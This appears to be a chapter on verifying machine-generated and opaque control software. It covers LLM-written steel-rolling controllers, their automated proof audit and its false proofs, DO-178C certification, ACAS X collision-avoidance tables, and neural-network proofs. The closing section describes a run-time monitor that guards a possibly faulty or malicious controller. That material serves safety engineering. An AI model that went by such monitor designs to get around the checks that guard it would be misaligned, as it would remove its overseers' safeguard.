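Users who want their own filter have to express their preferences themselves. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on videos about gun control. Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", so that their filters could be tested against their own labels. They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order.

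The first tool trained a classifier on comments that the participant labeled. The second let participants write rules from phrases to include and exclude, with a language model suggesting similar phrases. The third sent a written prompt to GPT-4. Participants generally made better filters, and made them faster, by writing prompts. Precision was about the same with all three tools, but the prompts caught more of the comments that participants wanted removed. This fits the results on offensive language, where patterns also missed a lot.

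Participants still had reasons to choose the other tools. They found rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic or event, and labeling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. Rules also gave them more control and a clearer view of what the filter was doing. The results may differ for ordinary users with ordinary feeds, because most participants were university students and Wang and colleagues chose the comments so that about half were toxic.

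Participants struggled to improve on their first attempt with all three tools. With prompts, precision and recall often stopped rising within five minutes. Some participants then pasted in comments the model had misjudged, and others rewrote their prompts to look like rules. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the methods separate, so they did not test whether people do better by labeling comments, having a language model write patterns from the labels, and then editing the patterns.

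## Controlling a narrow machine: generated programs for hot steel rolling

A steel mill is a far simpler setting than an online forum. A control program needs only a few measurements, and engineers can write down much of what it must never do. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write control programs for a simulated rolling mill, then tried to prove that the programs were safe.

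### The rolling task

In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a slab of steel between rollers in repeated passes until it reaches the ordered thickness. Before each pass, someone has to choose how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to turn the rollers. The choices interact, because waiting cools the steel but also lets its grains grow, and the customer wants a certain grain size. A typical job in the study reduces a slab from 100 to 10 mm thick, cools it from about 1,100 to 900 °C, and shrinks its grains from 200 to 12 micrometers.

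The control program receives ten numbers: the current and target values for thickness, grain size and temperature, the rolling force and torque, the mill's limit on thickness reduction per pass, and the number of passes so far. It returns a reduction in steps of 0.1 mm, a waiting time between 1 and 120 seconds, and one of seven speeds. The simulator also supplies a list of allowed actions. If h is the current thickness, t the target and L the mill's limit, the largest allowed reduction is

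m = min(L, 0.7 × h, h − t)

rounded down to a tenth of a millimeter. The simulator ignores any reduction smaller than 1 mm and leaves the slab as it was. The job ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

A scoring formula subtracts five points per pass and adds points for using the mill's capacity and for reaching the right grain size and temperature. It also subtracts points when a pass exceeds the mill's force or torque limit, but doesn't forbid such a pass. Siboni and colleagues wrote this formula themselves, although language models can also write such formulas.

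### Searching for a program

In each round of the search, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes three strategies in words, picks the most promising one and writes it as a Python function. The simulator runs the function on eight jobs and reports the score for each, broken down into its parts. The breakdown can show, for example, that the program loses most of its points on temperature. In the next round the model tries to fix the weakest part. If several rounds bring no improvement, the prompt tells it to try a completely different approach. These attempts often failed, and in one long run three of four scored below −79. The prompt also includes the simulator's source code and notes on metallurgy, so the model doesn't have to work out the physics by trial and error.

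Siboni and colleagues ran the search 52 times, for 730 rounds in total. The best program scored 55.5 on the eight jobs, and a simple handwritten controller scored 41.0. The handwritten controller always takes 80 percent of the mill's limit until the slab is nearly finished, waits ten seconds after every pass and sets the speed from the temperature. The median run's best program scored 30.4, below the handwritten controller, so a factory would have to run many searches and keep the best program.

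The winner also beat the handwritten controller on 81 jobs that the search had not used, scoring 60.9 to 46.7, so its lead on the eight jobs was not just luck. It missed the target temperature by 7.7 degrees on average, compared with 38.8. However, it exceeded the mill's limits 13 times, while the handwritten controller did so 4 times. Using too much torque can still raise the total score if the pass gains more points elsewhere than it loses. In a real mill, excessive torque may damage the machine, so the scoring formula would have to penalize violations much more heavily or rule them out. Siboni and colleagues say that a more carefully engineered handwritten controller might narrow the difference in score.

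### Reading the best program

The winning program uses three rules, checked in order, to set how much thickness to remove. In these rules, "remaining" means the current thickness minus the target thickness.

- If the remaining thickness is no larger than the largest allowed reduction, take it all off in one final pass.
- If the remaining thickness is smaller than the largest allowed reduction, take off half.
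- Otherwise, choose a strain s according to the grain size and take off h × (1 − e⁻ˢ).

The strain is 0.8 if the grains are more than twice the target size, 0.4 if they are somewhat too large, and 0.1 if they are small enough. For a 100 mm slab with coarse grains, the formula gives a thickness reduction of 55 mm, which the program then lowers to what the mill can handle.

The second rule can never run while there is steel left to roll off. Whenever the remaining thickness is smaller than the largest allowed reduction, the first rule has already applied and returned an answer. A comment in the code describes the second rule as a conservative split into two passes, so an engineer who trusted it would expect a gentle finish that never happens. Siboni and colleagues point this out when discussing the printed code. Their automated audit checks for dead paths but did not flag this one.

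*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* contains the opposite mistake, a condition that always holds. One of its programs catches a ball in a cup and adjusts the cup sideways only if the distance to the ball is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so an engineer could delete the condition without changing the program's behavior.

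The rest of the rolling program is easy to follow. If the steel is more than 25 degrees too hot, the program waits between 5 and 40 seconds, in proportion to the excess. At 100 degrees too hot, it waits 26 seconds. It slows the rollers when the force exceeds 70 percent of a fixed limit and speeds them up when the force is very low. The published excerpt omits some helper functions, but none of the rules it includes accounts for torque. This might explain why 11 of the 13 violations involved the torque limit. An engineer could add a torque rule in a few lines and rerun the 81 jobs.

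### Five layers of automated checks

Nobody wants to read every program that a search produces, so Siboni and colleagues built an audit that takes about a twentieth of a second per program. It has five layers:

1. A set of 29 checks examines the code without running it. They look for things like file access, division by a number that could be zero, and information that the program secretly keeps from one pass to the next.
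2. Interval analysis works out the range of every quantity in the program from the ranges of its inputs. If the thickness lies between 5 and 110 mm and the target between 5 and 15 mm, the remaining thickness lies between −10 and 105 mm. The range is safe but too wide, because the method ignores the fact that a slab is never thinner than its target.
3. A catalogue of 11 specifications states what a sensible controller should do. Three concern safety: never roll below the target thickness, never exceed the mill's limit on reduction, and never request a negative reduction. Others require, for instance, that a thicker slab gets at least as large a reduction.
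4. A theorem prover called Z3 tries to prove the specifications.
5. For whatever Z3 can't handle, the audit runs the program on 207 inputs, of which 200 are random and 7 are awkward cases chosen by hand.

To prove a specification, the audit translates the program into equations with variables for the measured values. Z3 then searches the permitted ranges for values that would break the specification. If it finds some, it returns them as a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the specification holds for every input in those ranges.

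The first safety property follows from the limits on the reduction r. The program picks r from the allowed actions, so r ≤ m, and m ≤ h − t by definition. Rolling below the target would require r > h − t, which contradicts these two inequalities.

For specifications that compare two situations, the audit translates the program twice and makes all the inputs equal except one, such as the rolling force. Z3 then checks whether the copy with the higher force could ever set a higher speed than the other copy. Z3 proved that this is impossible for 45 of the 174 programs that Siboni and colleagues audited and found counterexamples for 2. The audit relied on tests for the other 127. The tests also showed that 92 of the programs never changed the speed in response to force or temperature.

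Z3 proved the three safety properties for all 174 programs, but the guarantee is narrow. All three properties follow from choosing an allowed action, and the simulator would have blocked any other action. On a real mill, the proofs would depend on the list of allowed actions being correct. They also cover only inputs within the stated ranges and assume the program returns an answer without crashing. Some programs did crash when the mill's limit was 60 mm, which is outside the 20 to 50 mm range the proofs cover.

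The specifications also don't cover force and torque, which is why the best program could pass the audit with no errors and still violate the mill's limits 13 times. The program outputs a reduction, a time and a speed. The torque these produce depends on the steel and the machine, so a proof about torque would need equations for the mill as well as for the program.

### Faults in the audit tool

Running the audit on 174 programs revealed several faults in the audit itself. Twenty-two sound programs appeared to break the rules because the test layer's lists of allowed actions differed slightly from the simulator's. Other faults crashed the audit on two generated programs and on the handwritten controller. Both kinds of fault waste time, but people notice them.

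Two others produced false proofs. When the translator couldn't turn code into equations, it kept the variable's old value and continued. For the best program, Z3 therefore checked a controller that always requests a reduction of zero. Such a controller never gives a thicker slab a smaller reduction, so Z3 reported the specification as proved. The real program violates it: with a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm, it requests 2.0 mm for a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm for a slab of 7.05 mm. None of the 207 test inputs revealed this violation either. The audit had issued false or baseless proofs of this specification for 63 programs.

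The other false proof was for a specification that required longer waiting times for steel with finer grains. Its encoding compared a formula with itself, so it was true for all 174 programs. After the correction, Z3 could prove it for 98 of them.

Z3's answers were correct for the equations it received, but those equations described a different program. This is a weak point in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to rely on a small proof checker, because people also have to trust the translator that turns the program and the specification into mathematics. A false proof is more dangerous than a false alarm because it gives people a reason to stop looking. Siboni and colleagues changed the translator so that it discards any value it cannot determine with certainty and passes the specification on to the tests. They also wrote tests for the translator, which anyone certifying safety-critical software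 would want to see as well.

### How a safe program got stuck

The 81 test jobs varied one condition at a time around a typical job. Siboni and colleagues also tried 42 less typical jobs, such as those with thicker slabs, thinner targets or several conditions changed at once. The best program failed to finish five of these 42.

In one of these jobs, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. It got as far as 5.400015 mm and stopped making progress:

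1. The remaining thickness was 5.400015 − 2 = 3.400015 mm.
2. The largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm, because the simulator works in steps of 0.1 mm.
3. The final pass requires the remaining thickness to be no larger than this. It was larger by 0.000015 mm, so the program skipped the final pass.
4. The strain rule took over. The grains were already small enough, so the strain was 0.1 and the reduction 5.400015 × (1 − e^−0.1) = 0.51 mm, which the program rounded to 0.5.
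5. The simulator ignored the request because it was below 1 mm. The slab was still 5.400015 mm thick, and the program made the same request again until it ran out of passes.

The program satisfied all three safety properties throughout. In fact, a program that does nothing at all satisfies them, since a reduction of zero never goes below the target, never exceeds the limit and isn't negative. The catalogue had no specification requiring the program to make progress. According to Siboni and colleagues, one more line would have caught the fault:

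if h − t ≥ 1 and m ≥ 1, then r ≥ 1

If at least 1 mm remains to be removed and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the program must request at least 1 mm. In the stalled job, 3.400015 mm remained (h − t) and the mill allowed 3.4 mm (m), but the program requested 0.5 mm (r), which broke the rule.

The 2 mm target was outside the range the audit covers, but the program also breaks the new rule inside that range. The 7.05 mm slab that exposed the false proof had 2.05 mm left to roll, and the program's request for 0.7 mm would have had no effect.

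Even this rule doesn't guarantee that a job gets finished. A program that took off exactly 1 mm per pass would obey the rule but would need 90 passes to get from 100 to 10 mm, and the job ends after 25 passes. A stronger specification would have to limit the number of passes. Such a limit is harder to prove because it depends on a whole sequence of decisions and how the steel responds to them.

Simulating unusual jobs exposed the stall. On the six jobs with very thin targets, the best program averaged −17.2 points and the handwritten controller averaged 33.1. A careful reader of the program might have found the stall, because the dead rule and the skipped final pass are in neighboring lines, but only if they also knew that the simulator rounds down to 0.1 mm and ignores small reductions.

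Siboni and colleagues recommend keeping about four programs with different strengths, simulating each new job with all of them, and using whichever does best. A set of four from the same search failed on only one of the 42 unusual jobs, and a set from another search finished them all. However, engineers have to inspect four programs instead of one, and the choice among them is only as good as the simulator.

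### Comparisons with neural controllers

The steel study has no neural controller to compare the programs with, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap. Siboni and colleagues left one out because the two approaches need different amounts of simulation and the formal audit can't be applied to a network. Four other works make the comparison. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated decision trees that drive a simulated car on a highway. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolved a 59-line program for LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) generated programs for six Atari video games, and *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) used a coding agent to write programs for 57.

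Each comparison was against a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a controller by trial and error. The table includes the number of training steps.

| Task and measure | Network's training steps | Generated program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, seconds of safe driving | 90,000 | 25.2 | 10.9 |
| LunarLander, attempts that succeed | 1 million | 70% | 60% |
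| LunarLander, average score | 1 million | 144 | 214 |
| Six Atari games, games with the higher score | 100,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Six Atari games, games with the higher score | 20 million | 3 | 3 |
| 57 Atari games, median score (human level = 1) | 10 million | 0.81 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The programs do best against networks that have had little training. Ahmed and colleagues' programs beat the network on all six games after 100,000 steps and on three after 20 million. On the 57 games, Weng's programs were clearly ahead at one million steps and slightly behind two versions of PPO at ten million. Needing fewer steps is a substantial advantage on a real machine, where every failed attempt takes time and may break something. It matters less in a simulator, where a developer can easily train the network for longer.

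The driving result therefore looks better than it is, since 90,000 steps is very little training. It also rests on 20 random traffic scenarios, in which the trees' average time fell to 13.6 seconds in the densest traffic. Zeng and colleagues also make a more informative comparison, with a language model that drives the car itself. It managed 23.0 seconds in normal traffic, slightly less than the tree that the same model could write, and it took about 14 seconds to make each decision in a simulation that requires one every second.

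LunarLander shows that the size and even the direction of the gap between the program and the network can depend on the measure. Guo and colleagues count an attempt as a success if it scores at least 200 points. If 70 percent of the program's attempts scored at least 200 and the average was 143.6, the failures averaged 12 points at most. The network's average score was 214, with a reported spread of only 27, so most of its failures were probably near misses. For a spacecraft, the severity of the failures matters more than a difference of ten percentage points in the success rate. That difference is also only one landing if each percentage comes from ten attempts, as the scores during the search did.

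In these results, neither the programs nor the networks consistently do better on simple control tasks, which favors the readable program, as it did with the pneumonia models. But the LunarLander program's errors can't be considered equal to the network's while it still has hard failures.

Research on factory scheduling has produced similar results, although no language model wrote the programs. Hu, Zhang and Baier (*Scheduling That Speaks*, 2026) used an ordinary search to find short programs that choose between familiar rules such as "do the shortest operation first". They report that these programs produced better schedules than neural methods on eight public collections of problems. Their example program has only two conditions, but each depends on a weighted sum of five measurements, with weights like 0.79 and −1.84. A planner can calculate what the program will do but may find it hard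 to judge whether the program is sensible.

### Which machines suit a generated program

Rolling suits a generated program for several reasons. The program has only ten inputs, and each one means something to an engineer. The simulator runs a job in less than a second, so it can test every candidate program on more than a hundred jobs. The most important limits are easy to state as inequalities. Engineers also know which way each output should move, for example that higher force calls for lower speed, so they can check the program against that knowledge, which Amsterdam's reviewers lacked for the welfare model.

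Such programs can also be easy to adjust when the machine changes. Ahmed and colleagues generated three programs for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and then altered the physics. The programs still worked in many cases. They failed in five combinations of program and change, and refitting only the numbers in the code fully repaired three of these. When gravity pulled upward, new numbers were not enough because the logic was wrong.

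Camera images are much harder to handle in readable code. Ahmed and colleagues used separate software to extract the positions and speeds of the objects on the screen, then gave their programs that list. Weng shows that a program can sometimes work directly from the image. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a program that finds the ball and paddle by their colors reached the maximum score of 864. But the colors in Breakout never change, and there are no shadows. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. A car or robot that relies on cameras would therefore need a network to recognize its surroundings, and any proof about the control program would hold only if the network had recognized them correctly.

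Walking and other movements that constantly make and break contact are difficult for a different reason. Small timing errors make a robot fall, and few people could write down the right timing. Ahmed and colleagues' program for a simulated one-legged hopper moved it 1.46 m in 1,000 steps, and their program for a humanoid left it 0.44 m behind its starting point. Both still earned a fair number of points because the scoring rewards staying upright. Their program for a two-legged running figure, which can't lose points by falling over, covered 212 m.

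Weng made much more progress with a simulated four-legged robot, but the program became harder to predict. A readable program that moved the legs in a rhythm and corrected for balance scored about 3,160. The score rose above 6,000, which is typical of neural controllers, only after the coding agent added a planning step. Before every movement, the program now simulates dozens of small variations and chooses the best. An engineer can read how it chooses, but can't predict the robot's next movement without running the simulation.

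*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* presents a program of under 35 lines for another four-legged robot. The program has no planning step. It picks one of three fixed lists of 12 commands depending on the robot's posture, scales the commands and adds a little random noise. A reader can see all 36 numbers in the lists but can't tell from them why the robot walks or when it will fall.

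## Certifying safety software: DO-178C and aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that its software is good enough, while the owner of a rolling mill can largely decide this alone. For software on commercial aircraft, American, European and Canadian regulators rely mainly on the standard DO-178C. Under it, developers must show why each piece of a program is there and that they have checked it. This is hard to do for neural networks, but quite easy for some other software that nobody can read. The common argument that such standards favor transparent models because they require logic people can inspect is therefore only partly right.

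### Levels, tracing and coverage

The American standards body RTCA published the first version of the standard in 1982 and completed the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) spell out the argument that the standard leaves implicit, that software is safe enough for its purpose if its developers meet a list of objectives. How many objectives they must meet depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed.

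| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

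An independent check means that the person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code is not the person who wrote it.

Many of DO-178C's objectives concern tracing, which means recording the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. For example, an aircraft may have to warn its crew if it flies low with the landing gear up. Engineers turn this into a detailed requirement, such as "sound the warning if the gear is up and the height is below 500 feet", and then into code and tests. They can then use the links to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

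Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

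Suppose the warning also has a test button, so that it sounds if (A and B) or C, where A means "gear up", B "below 500 feet" and C "button pressed". Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: gear up | B: below 500 feet | C: button pressed | Warning sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so they show that the gear matters. Likewise, tests 1 and 3 show that height matters, and tests 3 and 4 show that the button does. At least four tests are needed. If the pair for A and the pair for B share a test, those three tests all have the same value of C, so a fourth is needed to show that C matters. If the pairs share no test, they already make up four tests. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, gives the general minimum as n + 1 tests for n conditions. A decision with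 ten conditions therefore needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

Coverage would have caught two of the faults described earlier. No test can reach the dead rule in the steel-rolling program, so the program would fail even at Level C until somebody removed or explained the rule. The ball-catching program would fail at Level B because one of its conditions is always true. But coverage can't reveal that the steel-rolling program lacks a rule for torque, because there is no code to cover. Tracing would reveal the missing rule if somebody had written a requirement about torque.

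### Do the standards require readable logic?

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the purpose of verification as making sure that software does everything it should do and nothing else. Engineers review source code to check this, and readable code makes the review much easier. But DO-178C doesn't require one person to be able to follow a whole program. Holloway and Graydon note that the committee that wrote it was instructed to keep the objectives independent of any particular technology.

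DO-178C lets developers keep numbers that influence a program in a separate file, even if no reader could understand them. Developers must either verify the file together with the program or test the program over every range of values the file could contain, but they don't have to explain the numbers.

Tracing and coverage are hard to apply to neural networks. A network's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds, and a handful of tests will run all of it. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network behaves, which depends on the weights. Tracing doesn't work either, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "turn if another aircraft is straight ahead". EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe learned behavior fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do for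 ordinary software. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review by an engineering standards body, examines why people can't reliably apply existing standards to AI.

Developers can't make up for this with more testing. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures happened exactly that often, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be

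e^(−T / 1,000,000,000)

which falls to 5 percent only after three billion hours. To demonstrate the required rate with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about 340,000 years of flight without a failure. Hayhurst and colleagues make a similar point about software in general, and say that this is partly why the industry relies on structural coverage.

The corresponding standards in other industries also scale their requirements to the possible harm. IEC 61508, for industrial equipment, and ISO 26262, for cars, each have four safety levels and highly recommend MC/DC at the top one. IEC 62304, for medical software, has three classes and requires documented requirements, risk controls and tests, but does not specify a coverage measure. ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring readability, because it lists readability and comprehensibility among the properties that source code should have,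 but it does not extend this to a network's weights.

A short generated program fits DO-178C's rules well, but meeting them doesn't prove that the program is safe. According to Holloway and Graydon, DO-178C depends fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirements are wrong, a program can be dangerous even after developers have traced every line to a requirement and tested it. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good record, but that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" would mean. Trained pilots, backup systems and accident investigations may account for much of that record.

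### A collision-avoidance table that nobody can read

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It often raises false alarms. Its successors, the ACAS X family, include ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. ACAS Xu can also advise turning left or right. The history of ACAS X shows how regulators and engineers can deal with logic too large to read, although no language model helped write it.

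Engineers did not write ACAS X's decisions by hand. They specified how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the best advice in advance for every situation. For a situation s and a piece of advice a, it calculates the expected total cost:

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next situations s′, each weighted by its probability, and the minimum is over the advice a′ available then. Suppose a collision has a cost of 100,000 and a turn has a cost of 1. If the turn leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, its expected cost is 1 + 10 = 11. If doing nothing leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance, its expected cost is 100, so the system advises the turn.

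The results go into tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe those for the drone's turns. Six quantities define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. The number of situations in a table is

41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89.8 million

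and there are five tables, one for each piece of advice the system might have given last. In flight, the software rounds the measurements to the nearest entry and picks the advice with the lowest cost. The options are no turn, a weak turn to either side or a strong turn to either side.

Anybody can read a single entry, but reading all five tables at one entry per second would take 14 years without sleep. The entries also give only costs, with no reasons for them, so the tables are not a transparent model. They are still easy to verify, because a computer can go through every entry. They also serve as the specification, so software is correct if it gives the same advice as the tables in every situation, which a computer can check completely.

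The main obstacle was memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table for horizontal turns exceeds two gigabytes even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has half a gigabyte of memory.

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the best-known attempt to shrink the drone tables. It reports that 45 small networks trained to imitate the tables performed as well as the original in simulation. The networks take up only 2.4 megabytes, according to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021).

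Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where they advise a turn. An overall average can hide this gap. For example, if the tables advise no turn in 90 percent of situations, a network that agrees on 98 percent of those and 58 percent of the rest agrees on 94 percent overall. However, Boniol and colleagues counted a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn as a disagreement, so many of the differences may be harmless.

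Christensen and colleagues studied a method called a Safety Net, which eliminates the disagreements. Engineers run the network on every entry in the full table and store the ones it gets wrong in a correction table. In flight, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. An inaccurate network can still be part of a correct system, but it needs a bigger correction table. In the best designs, the network got at least 97 percent of the entries right. For a simplified version of the drone system, the network and correction table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the full table.

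The guarantee covers only the situations in the table, so it holds in flight only if the software first rounds each measurement to the nearest entry. The simplified system also treats both aircraft's speeds as fixed. Tables for the full system could be up to 10,000 times larger than those Christensen and colleagues compressed, so the networks may not perform as well on them.

Boniol and colleagues shrank the tables without using a network. They turned each table into a binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree of yes-or-no questions but stores identical branches only once. Neighboring situations usually call for the same advice, so many branches can be merged. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3, and the advice stayed the same. On four small embedded computers, a decision took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The diagrams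 store only the selected advice and not the costs, so they can't handle several approaching aircraft at once.

The five diagrams come to about 1.5 million lines of C code, so they are hardly easier to understand than the tables.

A language model might be able to write a much shorter program that imitates the tables, though nobody appears to have published such an attempt for ACAS X. Engineers could compare the program with all 449 million entries and put the exceptions in a correction table, as with a network. If the program matched 97 percent of the entries, about 13 million exceptions would remain. A person could read the program's general policy but not that many exceptions, which would probably include many of the close encounters that matter most.

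### What the proofs established

The drone networks became a popular test for methods of proving properties of neural networks. Early work defined ten properties the networks should have. One is that the network must advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers proved these properties for some of the 45 networks.

Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the diagrams, which match the tables exactly. For each property, a program searches for a situation that meets the property's conditions but gets the wrong advice. If it finds none, the property holds everywhere. Six properties held, but each of the other four failed on at least two of the five tables, and the program produced entries that break them. This means people had been proving properties that the reference system doesn't have, though it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier proofs,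 which covered only some of the networks. Either the tables contain mistakes or the people who wrote the properties misjudged what good advice looks like, and a proof can't settle which.

Properties of single decisions also don't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the outcome depends on a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove safety over whole encounters. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They started from every way two aircraft at the same altitude could come within 500 feet, divided these into 1,267,200 groups, and worked backward one second at a time. If any path led back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system could fail.

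Bak and Tran usually found such a path within a minute, and replaying it with the original networks also ended in a near collision. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of an aircraft approaching from behind, and the network turned it back into that aircraft's path. When they limited the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove that a version that rounds its measurements was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

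Random simulation is a poor substitute for proof because it can miss near collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions in each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of that size contained none, although the proof method found some. But Bak and Tran analyzed networks from an early prototype and did not run the same analysis on the tables, so the tables may fail in some of the same encounters.

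*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for networks in two simpler, open-source systems modeled on early versions of ACAS X. It is therefore possible to prove a property of an opaque network. Whether a proof succeeds depends at least as much on the size of the problem and the assumptions about the aircraft as on whether anybody can read the logic.

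### New rules for learned components

Regulators are now writing rules that would let developers certify some neural networks. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the public had three months to comment and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third edition of its AI guidance. The second edition, from 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight.

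EASA's guidance calls for evidence that ordinary software doesn't need. Christensen and colleagues describe its "W-shaped" process, which adds steps for managing training data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. Developers have to show that the model behaves stably throughout its intended conditions, including rare ones. EASA also wants explanations at a level that suits the situation. Pilots need to know a system's purpose, its limits and what its output means, but they don't need to be able to follow its weights.

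Since 2019, SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the date for supporting documents, including one on systems that learn by trial and error.

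The 2024 roadmap from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, favors starting with low-risk uses of AI. It separates models that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service, which are much harder to certify. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI.

Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown conventional methods can work for some learned components up to Level C, including one that recognizes runway signs. At Levels A and B, a readable program still has a large practical advantage. That advantage will shrink if the new rules make it practical to approve neural networks.

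### Checking generated code or qualifying its author

Aviation already has rules for software that writes software. Developers don't have to show that such a tool is reliable if they verify its output as thoroughly as if a person had written it. To skip some of those checks, they have to qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it works well enough to rely on, as described in a companion standard, DO-330. EASA applies the same principle to AI tools and says that a tool might not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

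For a language model, only the first option looks realistic. Qualifying a code generator means stating what it should produce for each input and showing that it does so, and nobody can do this for a model that may answer the same request in different ways. Developers would instead treat the language model as an unreliable programmer and check its code. This is essentially Skalse's argument that people can trust a checked program without trusting its author.

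The checks would still take work, because a generated program may contain numbers that come from no requirement. One example is the strain of 0.4 in the steel-rolling program, which the search kept because it scored well. DO-178C allows such choices, but engineers must record each one as a new requirement and pass it to the people responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft. This is manageable for a program with ten such numbers but impractical for one with 50,000 lines.

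Independence also becomes harder to ensure. If one language model writes the program, the tests and the review, it may misread a requirement the same way each time, and the tests and review will then miss the error. Putting a different employee in charge of each step would make the checks independent only in name. A person should at least write the tests from the requirements without using the model's interpretation.

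Tools that check software can also need qualification if they replace a manual check. The requirements are usually lighter than for a code generator, because a bad checker can miss an error but can't add one to the aircraft's software. The false proofs from the steel-rolling audit show why these requirements exist.

### A simple monitor for an opaque controller

Developers can also keep the opaque controller and use run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the controller and switches to a safe backup at the last moment when the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The monitor and backup must meet the strictest requirements, but the controller can meet weaker ones, so developers have much less software to certify at the strictest level. ASTM standard F3269 covers this arrangement in aircraft.

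Suppose an opaque controller flies a drone and a monitor has to keep it from hitting the ground. The monitor checks once a second. The drone is descending at speed v, the controller can increase this by at most b in one second, and the backup can pull up with an acceleration of a. The backup has to take over if the height is no more than

v + b/2 + (v + b)² / 2a

The first two terms are the greatest height the drone could lose before the next check, and the last is the height it needs to pull up after that. With v = 50 meters per second, b = 5 and a = 10, the monitor has to step in at 204 meters. The formula doesn't depend on how the controller makes decisions, so the proof holds even if the controller is faulty or malicious. The proof does assume that the height measurement is correct and that the backup can pull up as hard as specified.

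The same formula would also stop the drone from landing. Even in a gentle descent at 3 meters per second, it would make the drone pull up about 9 meters above the runway. The designers need an exception for landing, and they must prove that it can't apply at any other time. Real monitors need several such exceptions, and each one makes the monitor longer and harder to verify.

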